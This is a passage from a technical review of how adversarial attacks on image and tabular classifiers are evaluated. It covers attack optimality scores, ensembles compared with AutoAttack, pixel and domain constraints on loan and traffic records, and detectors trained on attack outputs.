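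A wrapper around the classifier counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns only correct labels and zero gradients, so the program finishes without finding anything new. The wrapper also keeps the closest adversarial example from the run, so an attack is not penalized if its code returns the last point instead of the best one.

The ℓ0 results show most clearly how little an unlimited success rate reveals. All figures are percentages, averaged over the classifiers.

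| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 optimality | ImageNet success | ImageNet optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 100 | 98.4 | 100 | 99.8 |
| FMN | 98.7 | 85.3 | 100 | 87.5 |
| VFGA | 94.4 | 80.2 | 63.6 | 71.2 |
| PGD-ℓ0 | 100 | 66.7 | 100 | 39.2 |
| PDPGD | 99.5 | 39.3 | 100 | 53.6 |

σ-zero, a minimum-norm attack designed for this norm, and PGD-ℓ0, a fixed-budget one, succeed on every image in both datasets. Yet σ-zero comes close to the best known distances and PGD-ℓ0 does not. VFGA fails on more than a third of the ImageNet images and still scores far higher than PGD-ℓ0, because it needs to change few pixels where it succeeds. Failures on the hardest images cost it little, since even the best distances there are close to ε₀.

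The averages don't show how much an attack's score varies between classifiers. On CIFAR-10, PGD-ℓ0 scores 42.6 on one adversarially trained network and 91.0 on the k-Winners-Take-All defence. The test procedure may also explain part of PGD-ℓ0's low average. A fixed-budget attack has to search for the smallest successful budget, so its 2,000 passes cover ten runs of about 100 iterations each, while σ-zero uses them all in one run. The targeted version of APGD is tested under the same rule, yet it has the highest ℓ∞ score on both datasets, 97.6 on CIFAR-10 and 99.2 on ImageNet.

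Several of AttackBench's developers also designed σ-zero, DDN or FMN. σ-zero leads the ℓ0 ranking and DDN leads the ℓ2 ranking, though DDN ties with APGD on CIFAR-10 at 92.9. The score uses only measured distances, which leaves little room for bias, but the choice of pass limit, default settings and classifiers could still favour some attacks.

### One attack, several implementations

Versions of the same attack can differ as much as different attacks do. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scores 90.9, but the ART library's version scores about 26. With no limit on perturbation size, their success rates are 100% and 98.8%. By default, the ART version starts five times from random points, while the original starts once, and the additional starts use up the allowed passes before the search reaches small budgets. This is not strictly a coding error, and the gap might shrink if more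 passes were allowed. But anyone who ran the ART version with its default settings under this pass limit would greatly overestimate the distances.

Some libraries also compute the gradients of two logits separately for FAB and for Carlini and Wagner's attack, so each iteration takes two backward passes instead of one. Counting passes rather than iterations accounts for this extra work.

Another reported gap, between two versions of APGD on ImageNet, is harder to interpret. Cinà and colleagues give the AdvLib version a score of 95.9 under ℓ2 and 97.0 under ℓ∞, and the original code 36.2 and 39.1. They note that the original uses the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib the DLR loss. The loss may not fully explain the gap, because the two versions perform about equally on CIFAR-10. Their results table also contradicts the text by listing the two as similar under ℓ2 on ImageNet, so this gap needs checking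 before anyone relies on it.

### How far a ranking carries over

Scoring attacks against the best of a pool predates AttackBench. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) split eight known attacks into components such as losses, norms, optimisers and random starts, then recombined these into 576 attacks. It ranked each attack by the area between its curve and the best curve.

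Their best curve uses, at each budget, the single attack that leaves the lowest accuracy. AttackBench instead picks the best attack for each input. Suppose one attack needs distances of 1 and 4 on two inputs, and another needs 4 and 1. At a budget of 1, using a single attack for both inputs gives a robust accuracy of 50%, while picking the best attack for each input gives 0%. AttackBench's curve is therefore never higher, and it better estimates what an attacker with all the attacks could do.

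Sheatsley and colleagues found that a single threshold can be misleading. On MNIST, DeepFool and FAB made accuracy drop almost vertically at tiny ℓ2 distances, but neither brought it below 1%. A common test measures the budget an attack needs to push accuracy under 1%, so both count as failures and rank 136th and 137th of 192, even though their curves are among the best. However, the Foolbox library's version of DeepFool scores only 40.6 in AttackBench under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, so even a comparison of whole curves depends on the data, the classifiers or the code.

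Sheatsley and colleagues measured this dependence across seven datasets, four of which describe phishing pages, network traffic or malware instead of images. Attack rankings transferred fairly well within a norm but poorly between norms, and the ranking on CIFAR-10 resembled none of the others. Adversarial training could change the rankings drastically. Under ℓ2 on MNIST, the ten attacks that did best against an ordinary network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against an adversarially trained one. An average over four or five classifiers, as in AttackBench, must therefore depend a good deal on which classifiers it includes.

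### Ensembles with a query limit

None of AttackBench's attacks scores 100, so combining several should give a lower curve. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, from July 2026, Scionis and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed number of queries (forward or backward passes) among the attacks in such an ensemble. Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, most of which can also start from random points or aim at particular wrong classes.

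The procedure begins with an empty ensemble. At each step, it tests giving one attack, or one additional start or target, a larger share (100 to 1,000 queries). It makes the change that raises the average optimality score most per added query, and repeats this until the total reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per input. Under ℓ∞, for example, the smallest ensemble uses 800 queries for FMN and 3,200 for two versions of APGD_min. Because each ensemble extends the smaller one, a user can stop early and resume later.

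Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles on 17 classifiers and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images each. The average scores on the two groups differ by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the ensembles are not overfitted to the first group. The table compares the largest ensemble with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out classifiers. The last two columns show robust accuracy at the standard budget for each norm, and lower values mean a stronger evaluation.

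| Norm | AutoAttack's average score | Ensemble's average score | Ensemble at least equal by score | Ensemble at least equal at the standard budget | Ensemble's robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 97.1 | 99.6 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2 | 99.6 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

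The ensemble's advantage is clearest under ℓ2. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack leaves 20.3% robust accuracy at the standard budget, compared with 15.5% for the ensemble. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger at the budget where evaluators normally use it.

AutoAttack also used fewer queries than the 12,000-query ensemble. It stops working on an input as soon as one of its attacks succeeds, so it averaged between 192 and 7,006 queries per input on the held-out classifiers. But those queries cover only one perturbation budget, whereas the ensemble's produce the whole curve. Under ℓ2, even the 4,000-query ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack at the standard budget on all 13 classifiers.

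### Interpolation and the pool

AutoAttack does not return a smallest distance for each input, so Scionis and colleagues scored it by running it at ten budgets for each classifier and joining the results with straight lines. Nine of the budgets were percentiles of the best distances, and the tenth was the standard budget. If robust accuracy is 40% at one budget and 10% at the next, the line gives 25% halfway between them, but the true value could be anywhere from 10% to 40%.

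If the nine percentiles divide the inputs into tenths, interpolating with straight lines would, in the worst case, put the area off by 5% of ρ · ε₀ and the score off by at least five points. Real curves are much smoother, so the actual error is probably far smaller, but the ensemble's average lead is only 2.4 points under ℓ2 and 0.3 under ℓ∞. Robustness curves also tend to flatten near the hardest inputs, where a straight line runs above the true curve and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. The comparison at the standard budget involves no interpolation and agrees with the ℓ2 result, so that result is reliable, but the ℓ∞ lead could well be an artefact of the interpolation.

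A second imbalance is that the ensemble's members come from the pool of attacks that defines the best curve, while AutoAttack's results are not included. If AutoAttack finds a closer adversarial example than any attack in the pool, the best curve does not change.

More generally, a score measures an attack only against the others in its pool, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. A score of 1 does not prove that the attack found the smallest possible changes. Adding an attack can also do more than lower the existing scores. Take five inputs and three attacks:

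| Attack | Distances on the five inputs | Score in a pool of C and D | Score after E joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 0.91 | 1 |
| D | 2, 2, 2, 2, 10 | 0.97 | 0 |
| E | 10, 10, 10, 10, 2 | not in the pool | 0 |

E is useless on four inputs, but on the fifth it reduces the best distance from 10 to 2. This lowers ε₀ from 10 to 2, so only distances below 2 count, and only C has one. The ranking of C and D reverses, although neither attack has changed. Such a reversal can happen only if the two curves cross, and it should be rare with thousands of inputs. But ε₀ still depends on a single input, however large the test set is. A fixed upper limit, chosen before the test, would avoid this problem.

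The pool in *Adversarial Frontiers* also contains only attacks that use gradients. If a defence makes gradients misleading, all these attacks may fail, and an attack can score close to 1 even though the true distances are much shorter. AutoAttack is less exposed to this problem because it includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients.

### Rankings of defences at other budgets

Researchers can also use the same curves to compare defences. Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's ranking of the defences at each of the ten budgets. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞ on ImageNet all ten moved by at least two.

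At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks has 70.3% robust accuracy under the largest ensemble, while a network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together has 58.9%. Their accuracy curves cross at larger budgets, and the second network has a slightly larger area under its curve over the whole range.

To rank defences without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each defence's curve by the area for a hypothetical model that matches the most robust defence on each input. This still involves an arbitrary choice, because every budget up to the limit counts equally. At the largest budgets, the perturbation may change what the picture shows, and a defence should get no credit for keeping its original label there. If the application fixes a realistic budget, robust accuracy at that budget is more relevant. The ranking also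 doesn't transfer between norms, since the CIFAR-10 network that ranks first under ℓ∞ is 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2.

Scionis and colleagues also propose a way to save queries. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new defence, because more queries can only lower its curve. This is a sound comparison of estimates, but it does not prove that the new defence is less robust. The established defence's curve is only an upper bound, and it may be high because the attacks failed on that defence.

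### Success rate and size in medical images

Curl and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They attacked four convolutional networks and three transformers on medical images of skin, tissue, eyes and chests, using seven attacks at five ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Across their 3,500 configurations, success rate had almost no correlation with ℓ2 size or with two common measures of image quality (r = −0.04 and −0.11).

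A robustness curve suggests a simpler explanation for the weak correlation between success and perturbation size. All seven attacks work within an ℓ∞ budget, which mainly determines the ℓ2 size of their output, so correlating success with size is nearly the same as testing whether success rises with the budget. A perfect attack's success rate can never fall as the budget grows, and how much it rises depends on which part of the curve the chosen budgets cover. If the curve is already close to its lowest level at 2/255, larger budgets add almost nothing and the correlation is near zero. The white-box attacks on transformers fit this description, with success rates between 99.5% and 100% at every budget.

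The choice of models makes the result even harder to interpret. Curl and colleagues never trained the networks on the medical labels (see the first section), so many of the attack's successes may be images the networks would misclassify anyway. The paper doesn't report accuracy on clean images, which would show how many. Fine-tuning the networks and attacking only the images they classify correctly would exclude these mistakes.

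The 3,500 configurations also overstate the amount of evidence, because each set of perturbed images appears once for every target network and only 980 sets are distinct. AttackBench is better evidence that success rate and perturbation size are separate properties, because it measures the distance for each image and finds large differences between attacks that all succeed.

### The easiest inputs instead of the average

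The optimality score, like success rate, averages over inputs. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026), Jung and Szyller instead examine how a defence behaves on the inputs that are easiest to attack. They plant such inputs, which they call canaries, in the training data.

To choose them, they first train a reference model. For each training image, they take the margin m between the true class and the strongest wrong class and compute

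m − ε · ‖∇m‖₁,

which estimates how low the margin could fall within an ℓ∞ budget of ε. For the linear classifier of the first section, with a margin of 1 and weights of 3 and 4, this is 1 − 7ε. They pick the images with the lowest values and replace their labels with the strongest wrong class. After training the defended model on the altered data, they check which canaries it has learned under the false label. They then run 20 PGD iterations from each of these to see whether a perturbation within the budget restores the original label.

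With adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 1% canaries, 500 images carried a false label, and the model learned 337 of them. Within a budget of 8/255, the attack restored the original label for 307, or 91.10%. An ordinary targeted attack on the same model at the same budget had a success rate of 36.82%. At 4/255, the attack had already restored 61.13%. Two other defences gave a similar contrast:

| Defence | Ordinary success rate | Canaries learned | Learned canaries restored | All canaries learned and restored |
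|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% | 61.4% |
| MART | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% | 71.4% |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% | 63.0% |

Jung and Szyller conclude that defences with similar ordinary results can have very different weak points. The fourth column supports this, but it counts only the canaries that the model learned, and the share learned also varies widely. Adversarial training and TRADES are almost equal when the results are calculated as a share of all canaries. TRADES may learn false labels more firmly, which would make them harder to reverse without making its correct answers safer.

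Restoring a canary's label also probably does not measure the same thing as an ordinary attack. The attack changes the model's output from a false label to the true one, so the result is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. Because the other training images of the true class favour the correct label around the canary, the model may assign the false label only in a small region. Moving an image out of that region should be easier than changing a correct label that similar training images support. It would be fairer to compare the canaries with the most vulnerable ordinary images than with the average.

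Certified defences, by contrast, guarantee that no change within a stated radius alters the label. Randomised smoothing, which classifies by a vote over noisy copies of the input, gave much weaker guarantees for canaries, the planted images. Their average guaranteed ℓ2 radius was 0.061, compared with 0.449 for ordinary images. No attack succeeded inside a guaranteed radius.

Robustness curves are a more direct way to study the weakest inputs, and they do not require false labels or retraining. The evaluator can report the perturbation budget at which the first 1% or 5% of correctly classified inputs become errors. This budget can differ greatly between two defences with the same area under the curve.

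## Which constraints the outputs satisfy

A wrong label is worth counting only if the system could receive the input that produced it. An adversarial image must stay within the norm budget, and its pixel values must be whole numbers from 0 to 255. A loan application or a record of network traffic must also follow the rules of its domain. An attack can enforce a constraint at every step of its search, repair its output afterwards or ignore the constraint. On the same classifier, this choice can change the success rate from nearly zero to over 90%.

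### Budget and pixel range

Fixed-budget attacks enforce the norm budget throughout. Minimum-norm attacks and HopSkipJump have no fixed budget, so the evaluator compares their final distance with a threshold.

It is easy to check whether an output stays within the pixel range, but harder to repair one that doesn't, because clipping it can undo the misclassification. DeepFool's formula for the shortest step does not account for the range. In the linear example of the first section, DeepFool moves the input by (−0.12, −0.16), which makes x₁ negative if it starts at 0.05. Clipping x₁ to 0 afterwards leaves a perturbation of (−0.05, −0.16) and a score of 0.21, so the classifier is right again. A search that stays within the range moves x₂ further instead and reaches the boundary with (−0.05, −0.2125), at a distance of 0.218.

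Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to keep pixels within the valid range during the search: clipping them after each step, clipping them inside the function being minimised, and using the tanh substitution. The second method can get stuck because, once a pixel is far above the maximum, a small change to it makes no difference after clipping. Its gradient is then zero, which gives the search no direction for lowering it. On MNIST with random target classes, the average ℓ2 distance was 3.41 with clipping after each step, 4.11 with clipping inside the function and 3.47 with the substitution. All three methods succeeded on every image, so they can be compared only by distance.

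PGD can satisfy both an ℓ∞ budget and the pixel range by clipping. Under an ℓ2 budget, it can project first and then clip the pixels to the range. The result satisfies both constraints, because clipping only moves pixels back towards their original values, but it may leave part of the budget unused.

### Projection onto the ℓ1 ball and the pixel range

Under an ℓ1 budget, applying the two limits one after the other can waste much of the budget. Projection onto the ℓ1 ball alone reduces the size of every change by the same amount λ and sets any change smaller than λ to zero. The joint projection adds the pixel range:

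zᵢ = sign(vᵢ) · max(|vᵢ| − λ, 0), clipped to lie between −xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ,

where x is the original image and v is the perturbation the attack proposes. If clipping alone brings v within the budget, λ is zero. Otherwise, a bisection finds the λ at which the absolute changes add up to exactly the budget.

Suppose three pixels have values 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the proposed perturbation is (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and the ℓ1 budget is 0.5. Pixel values cannot exceed 1, so the first pixel can rise by at most 0.2. Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball and the valid pixel range jointly shrinks each entry toward zero by λ = 0.05 and caps the first at 0.2. The result is (0.2, −0.25, 0.05), which uses the whole budget. Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball alone requires λ = 0.2 and gives (0.4, −0.1, 0). Clipping to the pixel range then reduces this to (0.2, −0.1, 0), which uses only 0.3 of the budget. Croce and Hein built the joint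 projection into the ℓ1 version of APGD.

### A cap on each pixel value

An ℓ1 budget limits the total change but not how the attack distributes it. With a budget of 4, an attack could take four pixel values from zero to full brightness or change thousands of values slightly. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, October 2026) capped the change to any single value at c to test how much ℓ1 attacks rely on large changes to a few values. With this cap, the limits in the projection become max(−c, −xᵢ) and min(c, 1 − xᵢ). If c is 16/255, an attack must change at least 64 values to spend a budget of 4.

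They ran the attacks APGD, FMN and SLIDE on six ordinary classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each of the 18 combinations, they looked for the tightest cap on the change to any value at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success. These caps were all between 2/255 and 32/255. With these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%.

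The 97% is partly a product of the selection rule, which rejects any cap that keeps less than 95% of an attack's uncapped success. The tightness of the caps is more informative. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, APGD succeeded on 89.0% of images without a cap and on 85.0% when no value could change by more than 4/255, so most of its success there doesn't depend on large changes to individual values. Results were less consistent on adversarially trained classifiers. On two transformers trained against ℓ∞ attacks, APGD kept less than 95% of its success at every cap tested.

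Some attacks succeeded more often with a cap than without one. On an ImageNet vision transformer, APGD's success rate was 63.50% without a cap, 78.75% with a cap of 32/255 and 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. Every output that satisfies a cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed some errors. The success rate with the 4/255 cap is 106% of the uncapped rate, but only 85% of the best rate found.

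Shirian and colleagues also compared enforcing the cap during the search with clipping the finished perturbation. They used 4,750 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, a budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255.

| Attack | Success with cap enforced during search | Success with clipping afterwards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 92.21% | 46.72% | 45 points |
| FMN | 91.94% | 3.83% | 88 points |

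Clipping the outputs after an attack and applying the cap during it both satisfy the same limits. But clipping discards any change above the cap, while an attack that works under the cap can move that change to other pixels. Clipping probably weakens FMN more than APGD because FMN's outputs lie just past the decision boundary, while APGD's usually lie further past it.

### Whole-number pixels

JPEG, PNG and BMP files store pixel values as whole numbers, usually from 0 to 255. Most attacks compute with fractional values and convert them to whole numbers only at the end, or not at all.

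Suppose an attack spreads an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.1 evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image. The image has 150,528 values, so each changes by 0.1/√150,528 = 0.00026, or about 0.07 of a pixel level. Rounding to the nearest level removes the perturbation. An evenly spread perturbation needs an ℓ2 distance of about 0.76 to survive rounding, because each value has to move by half a level. Some images with whole-number pixel levels do lie within a distance of 0.1, such as those that change 650 values by one level each. To find an adversarial example among them, the attack has to account for the whole-number constraint during the search.

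Rounding matters less for attacks with larger budgets. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is exactly eight levels, so FGSM's output at that budget already consists of whole numbers. A budget of 0.05 is 12.75 levels, so a change at the limit rounds to 13 and slightly exceeds the budget. The distance therefore has to be measured again after rounding.

Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) compared attacks with and without the requirement that pixel values be whole numbers in *Walking on the Edge*. They rounded the outputs of PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack at the end, while DDN rounds after every iteration. They ran PGD with several ℓ2 budgets and, for each image, kept the successful output closest to the original. The table shows results for 1,000 ImageNet images on Inception v3.

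| Attack | Average ℓ2 distance, fractions allowed | Average ℓ2 distance, whole numbers | Success within distance 1, fractions allowed | Success within distance 1, whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.11 | 1.85 | 61% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.37 | 1.70 | 23% | 0% |
| DDN | 0.28 | 0.43 | 99% | 97% |

When outputs must use whole numbers and distance is unlimited, all three attacks have a success rate of 100%. With a distance limit of 1, their success rates differ greatly. Requiring whole numbers increases DDN's average distance by about half, but that distance starts so low that nearly all of DDN's outputs stay within the limit.

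Rounding does not explain all the differences in the table. The Carlini–Wagner attack normally uses thousands of iterations, but here it had only 100, divided among five values of its constant c. PGD's unrestricted success rate was 95% with fractions and 100% with whole numbers, which is odd because rounding usually undoes errors near the boundary instead of creating them. On MNIST, where images have only 784 values and the distances are larger, the whole-number requirement changed the three averages by at most 0.04.

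A test on a single attack gives cleaner evidence about when to round. Zhang and colleagues designed boundary projection, which first causes a misclassification and then moves along the decision boundary to shorten the distance. With 100 iterations on ImageNet, its average distance was 1.43 when it rounded only at the end and 0.32 when it rounded after every iteration. The distance fell to 0.28 when the attack also adjusted its step lengths to allow for rounding. All three versions succeeded on every image. Frequent rounding helps because later iterations can correct the damage that rounding does.

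Carlini and Wagner ignore the requirement that pixel values be whole numbers while they search for an adversarial image, then round the result. If rounding makes the attack worse, they run a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time, keeping every value whole. They report that the greedy search never failed for any of their attacks, and they count successes only after converting the image to whole numbers. In one case, they fooled Inception v3 by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, a change of at most one level.

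Without such a repair, rounding can undo most of an attack's successes. In *DMS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how many adversarial examples still fooled an Inception v3 network for CIFAR-100 after their pixel values were converted to whole numbers. Rounding to the nearest level preserved 98.21% of PGD's successes but only 24.08% of the Carlini–Wagner attack's. PGD had a budget of 0.3, or about 77 levels, so a rounding error of up to half a level had little effect.

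Truncation, which drops everything after the decimal point, preserved 88.64% of the Carlini–Wagner successes, but it can make a perturbation much larger. If an attack lowers a value from 120 to 119.93, truncation turns the result into 119, so a decrease of 0.07 becomes a decrease of a full level. If half the changes in the evenly spread example are decreases, truncation raises the ℓ2 distance from 0.1 to about 1.08.

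Zhu and colleagues propose rounding each value up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient, which preserved 99.16% of the successful Carlini–Wagner attacks. This method can move a value by almost a full level, always in the direction that should raise the loss, so it works partly as an additional attack step. A fair comparison with ordinary rounding therefore needs the final distances as well as the success rates.

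### Rules that link the fields of a record

In tabular data, each input is a row of fields with separate meanings, and a small change to one field can make the whole row impossible. Some fields are outside the attacker's control, such as a credit score that the lender obtains itself. Others must stay within bounds or have a particular type, such as a whole number or one of several categories. Some rules also link fields. The total amount of a credit must equal the monthly payment times the number of months, and a borrower cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total.

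A loan dataset from the lending platform Lending Club has a more complicated rule. The monthly instalment I depends on the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of 332.14. If an attack lowers the loan to 9,900, it must also lower the instalment to 328.82. An attack that treats the fields as independent will almost never do this.

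*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) turns such rules into penalties that an attack can reduce. The penalty is max(0, a − b) for the rule a ≤ b, and |a − b| for a = b. If open accounts cannot exceed total accounts, a record with 12 open accounts and 10 in total has a penalty of 2.

Two attacks use these penalties. C-PGD subtracts them from the loss that PGD maximizes, and uses a separate repair step for rules that don't suit this approach. MoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm that needs no gradients. Over many generations, it selects the altered records that come closest to combining a wrong label, a small change and no broken rules.

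The table shows results on neural networks for 4,000 rejected loan applications and 389 records of traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers). "PGD and solver" passes PGD's output to a mathematical solver that searches for a valid record nearby.

| Data | Attack | Fools the classifier | Satisfies the rules | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 22.20% | 0% | 0% |
| Loans | PGD and solver | 0% | 2.43% | 0% |
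| Loans | C-PGD | 22.03% | 61.68% | 9.85% |
| Loans | MoEvA2 | 99.90% | 100% | 97.48% |
| Network traffic | PGD | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Network traffic | PGD and solver | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Network traffic | C-PGD | 17.57% | 0% | 0% |
| Network traffic | MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) fooled the traffic classifier every time, but none of the records it produced were valid. The solver could repair all of those records, but none of the repaired versions fooled the classifier.

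On the loan data, PGD's success rate is misleading whether or not the evaluator checks the rules. It is 22.20% if the rules are ignored and 0% if invalid records are discarded, but results with MoEvA2 show that at least 97.48% of the applications have a valid adversarial version. Although the rules restrict any attacker, PGD's 0% is mostly due to its having no means of following them.

### Newer attacks and benchmarks

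Gradient attacks now do far better on the loan data than C-PGD's 9.85%. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) replaced C-PGD with CAPGD, which uses APGD's momentum and its rule for halving the step size. After each step, CAPGD also recomputes every field that a rule defines by a formula, such as the instalment. The paper's combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and then MoEvA2 on the inputs where CAPGD failed.

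The experiments covered five network designs on four datasets, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on rescaled fields. The table shows robust accuracy for one design, TabNet, counting invalid outputs as failed attacks.

| Data | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 93.4% | 88.5% | 19.3% | 17.5% | 11.0% |
| Loans | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Network traffic | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
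| Intensive-care patients | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% |

CAA left between 0.0% and 53.6% robust accuracy on the loan data across the five designs. CAPGD, a gradient attack, failed completely against all five designs on the traffic data, which has 360 rules linking the fields. An evaluator using only gradient attacks would have called these networks robust.

Even the genetic search can fail if it runs for too few iterations. One traffic network, a design called RLN, had 94.0% robust accuracy against CAA with 100 search iterations and zero with 1,000. Two other designs stayed at 95.3% with 1,000 iterations, which is better evidence of robustness, but that figure is still only an upper bound on their robust accuracy.

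In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) extend these tests to more than 200 models and add defences. They found that adversarial training can help a great deal. On the loan data, it raised robust accuracy from 7.9% to 70.3% for TabTransformer and from 0.0% to 63.0% for RLN, but only from 2.4% to 10.4% for VIME. After adversarial training, TabNet's accuracy on rejected applications, the only ones the attacks target, fell to zero even without an attack.

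Simonetto and colleagues also found that, under standard training, a model's robustness to attacks that ignore the constraints was unrelated to its robustness to attacks that satisfy them. Testing with attacks that ignore the constraints therefore cannot show which of these models is safer in practice.

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, August 2026), the most recent benchmark, compares three ways of running the same attacks on financial data: without rules, with invalid outputs removed afterwards, and with the rules built into the search. On the Lending Club data, CAPGD averaged 3.7 valid successes with filtering afterwards. At the same budget, it averaged 2,832.3 when the search projected each record onto the rules, even though this version could not change fields outside the borrower's control. The larger count is probably around a tenth of the benchmark's test split, which holds about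 26,800 loans.

On a dataset of online card payments, projection also increased the number of valid successes, but blocking the fields an attacker cannot control reduced it again. Zeng and colleagues conclude that obeying the rules and having access to the right fields are separate conditions, since an attack can produce a consistent record that no attacker could submit.

Repair after the search can work if the repair method suits the rules. *CaFA* (2025) perturbs a record while preserving each field's type, then uses a logic solver to change selected fields until the record satisfies all the rules. It reached a higher rate of valid successes than PGD, C-PGD and MoEvA2 on three datasets. The attack learns from the data which rules link the fields, so an expert doesn't have to write them. But the learned rules may omit real ones or include patterns that hold in every training record but aren't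 real rules, so the success rate is only as reliable as the learned rules. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses CaFA to test another family of classifiers.

Some recent evaluations still omit these constraints. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) let their attack change every field of a network-traffic record and enforced no rules between fields. They state that their results measure the model's vulnerability and do not show that an attacker could generate such traffic. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) tested HopSkipJump on records with categorical fields, and the version designed for images produced invalid records. A constrained version respected the categories and took little additional time, so running time is a weak reason to omit such basic checks.

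### Counting success on the final input

The evaluator should test the input that the system receives, which can differ from the one the attack returned. For an image, this means saving the file, loading it again and applying the system's preprocessing before checking the label and measuring the distance. Saving to PNG rounds the pixel values, but JPEG compression changes them further, so an attack that still works after rounding may fail after JPEG compression. For a loan application, the system may calculate the instalment itself and overwrite the attacker's value, so the evaluator has to check the label after that calculation.

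Invalid outputs should count as failures and stay in the denominator of the success rate. Suppose an attack runs on 1,000 correctly classified inputs and fools the classifier on 900, but only 300 of those 900 outputs are valid. Its success rate is 30%. Excluding the 600 invalid outputs from the total would raise the rate to 75% (300 out of 400), so an attack could score higher by producing invalid outputs on difficult inputs.

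Publishing all three figures, as the 2021 table does, also shows why an attack failed. If an attack fools the classifier on 90% of inputs but does so with valid outputs on only 30%, its outputs for the other 60% fooled the classifier but broke the rules. The classifier may be just as vulnerable to valid outputs on those inputs, but testing this requires an attack that enforces the rules during its search.

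## Attack outputs as data for detectors

Many detectors learn from examples, so their developers first run one or more attacks and keep the outputs that fool the classifier. An attack's success rate determines how many examples it supplies, but not what those examples are like. A detector trained on inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence can miss inputs that it gets wrong by a narrow margin, and vice versa, even when all the attacks almost always succeed.

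### How a detector learns

The detector in Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, is a typical case. They built it in four steps:

1. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and kept the roughly 8,000 test images that it classified correctly.
2. They attacked each image and kept only the successful outputs, each paired with its original.
3. They applied a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, and used the strength of each wave as a feature.
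4. They fitted a logistic regression to 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

They repeated this for five attacks, then built a second detector from the outputs of the network's hidden layers. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a random adversarial image as more likely to be adversarial than a random clean one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 50%.

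| Attack | Success rate | AUC from the image | AUC from hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| BIM | 100% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| PGD | 100% | 97.9% | 99.6% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 60.9% | 92.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 56.1% | 93.3% |

Four of the attacks have the same success rate, but the first detector easily catches BIM and PGD and does little better than guessing on DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. BIM and PGD kept raising the loss within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, which leaves a clear pattern in the pixels. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are minimum-norm attacks and leave most of their trace in later layers, where the network makes its decision. In a layer-by-layer test, the AUC for DeepFool rose from 62.1% at the first layers to 94.8% at the last, while the AUC for BIM was already 97.5% at the first layers.

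Keeping only the successful outputs also affects which attacked images the detector is given. At a very small budget, a fixed-budget attack succeeds only on the images nearest the decision boundary. Separately, if the clean images have whole-number pixel levels and the attack outputs do not, a detector can tell them apart without learning anything about attacks, so it is safer to save the outputs as image files first.

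### Two tests for two kinds of error

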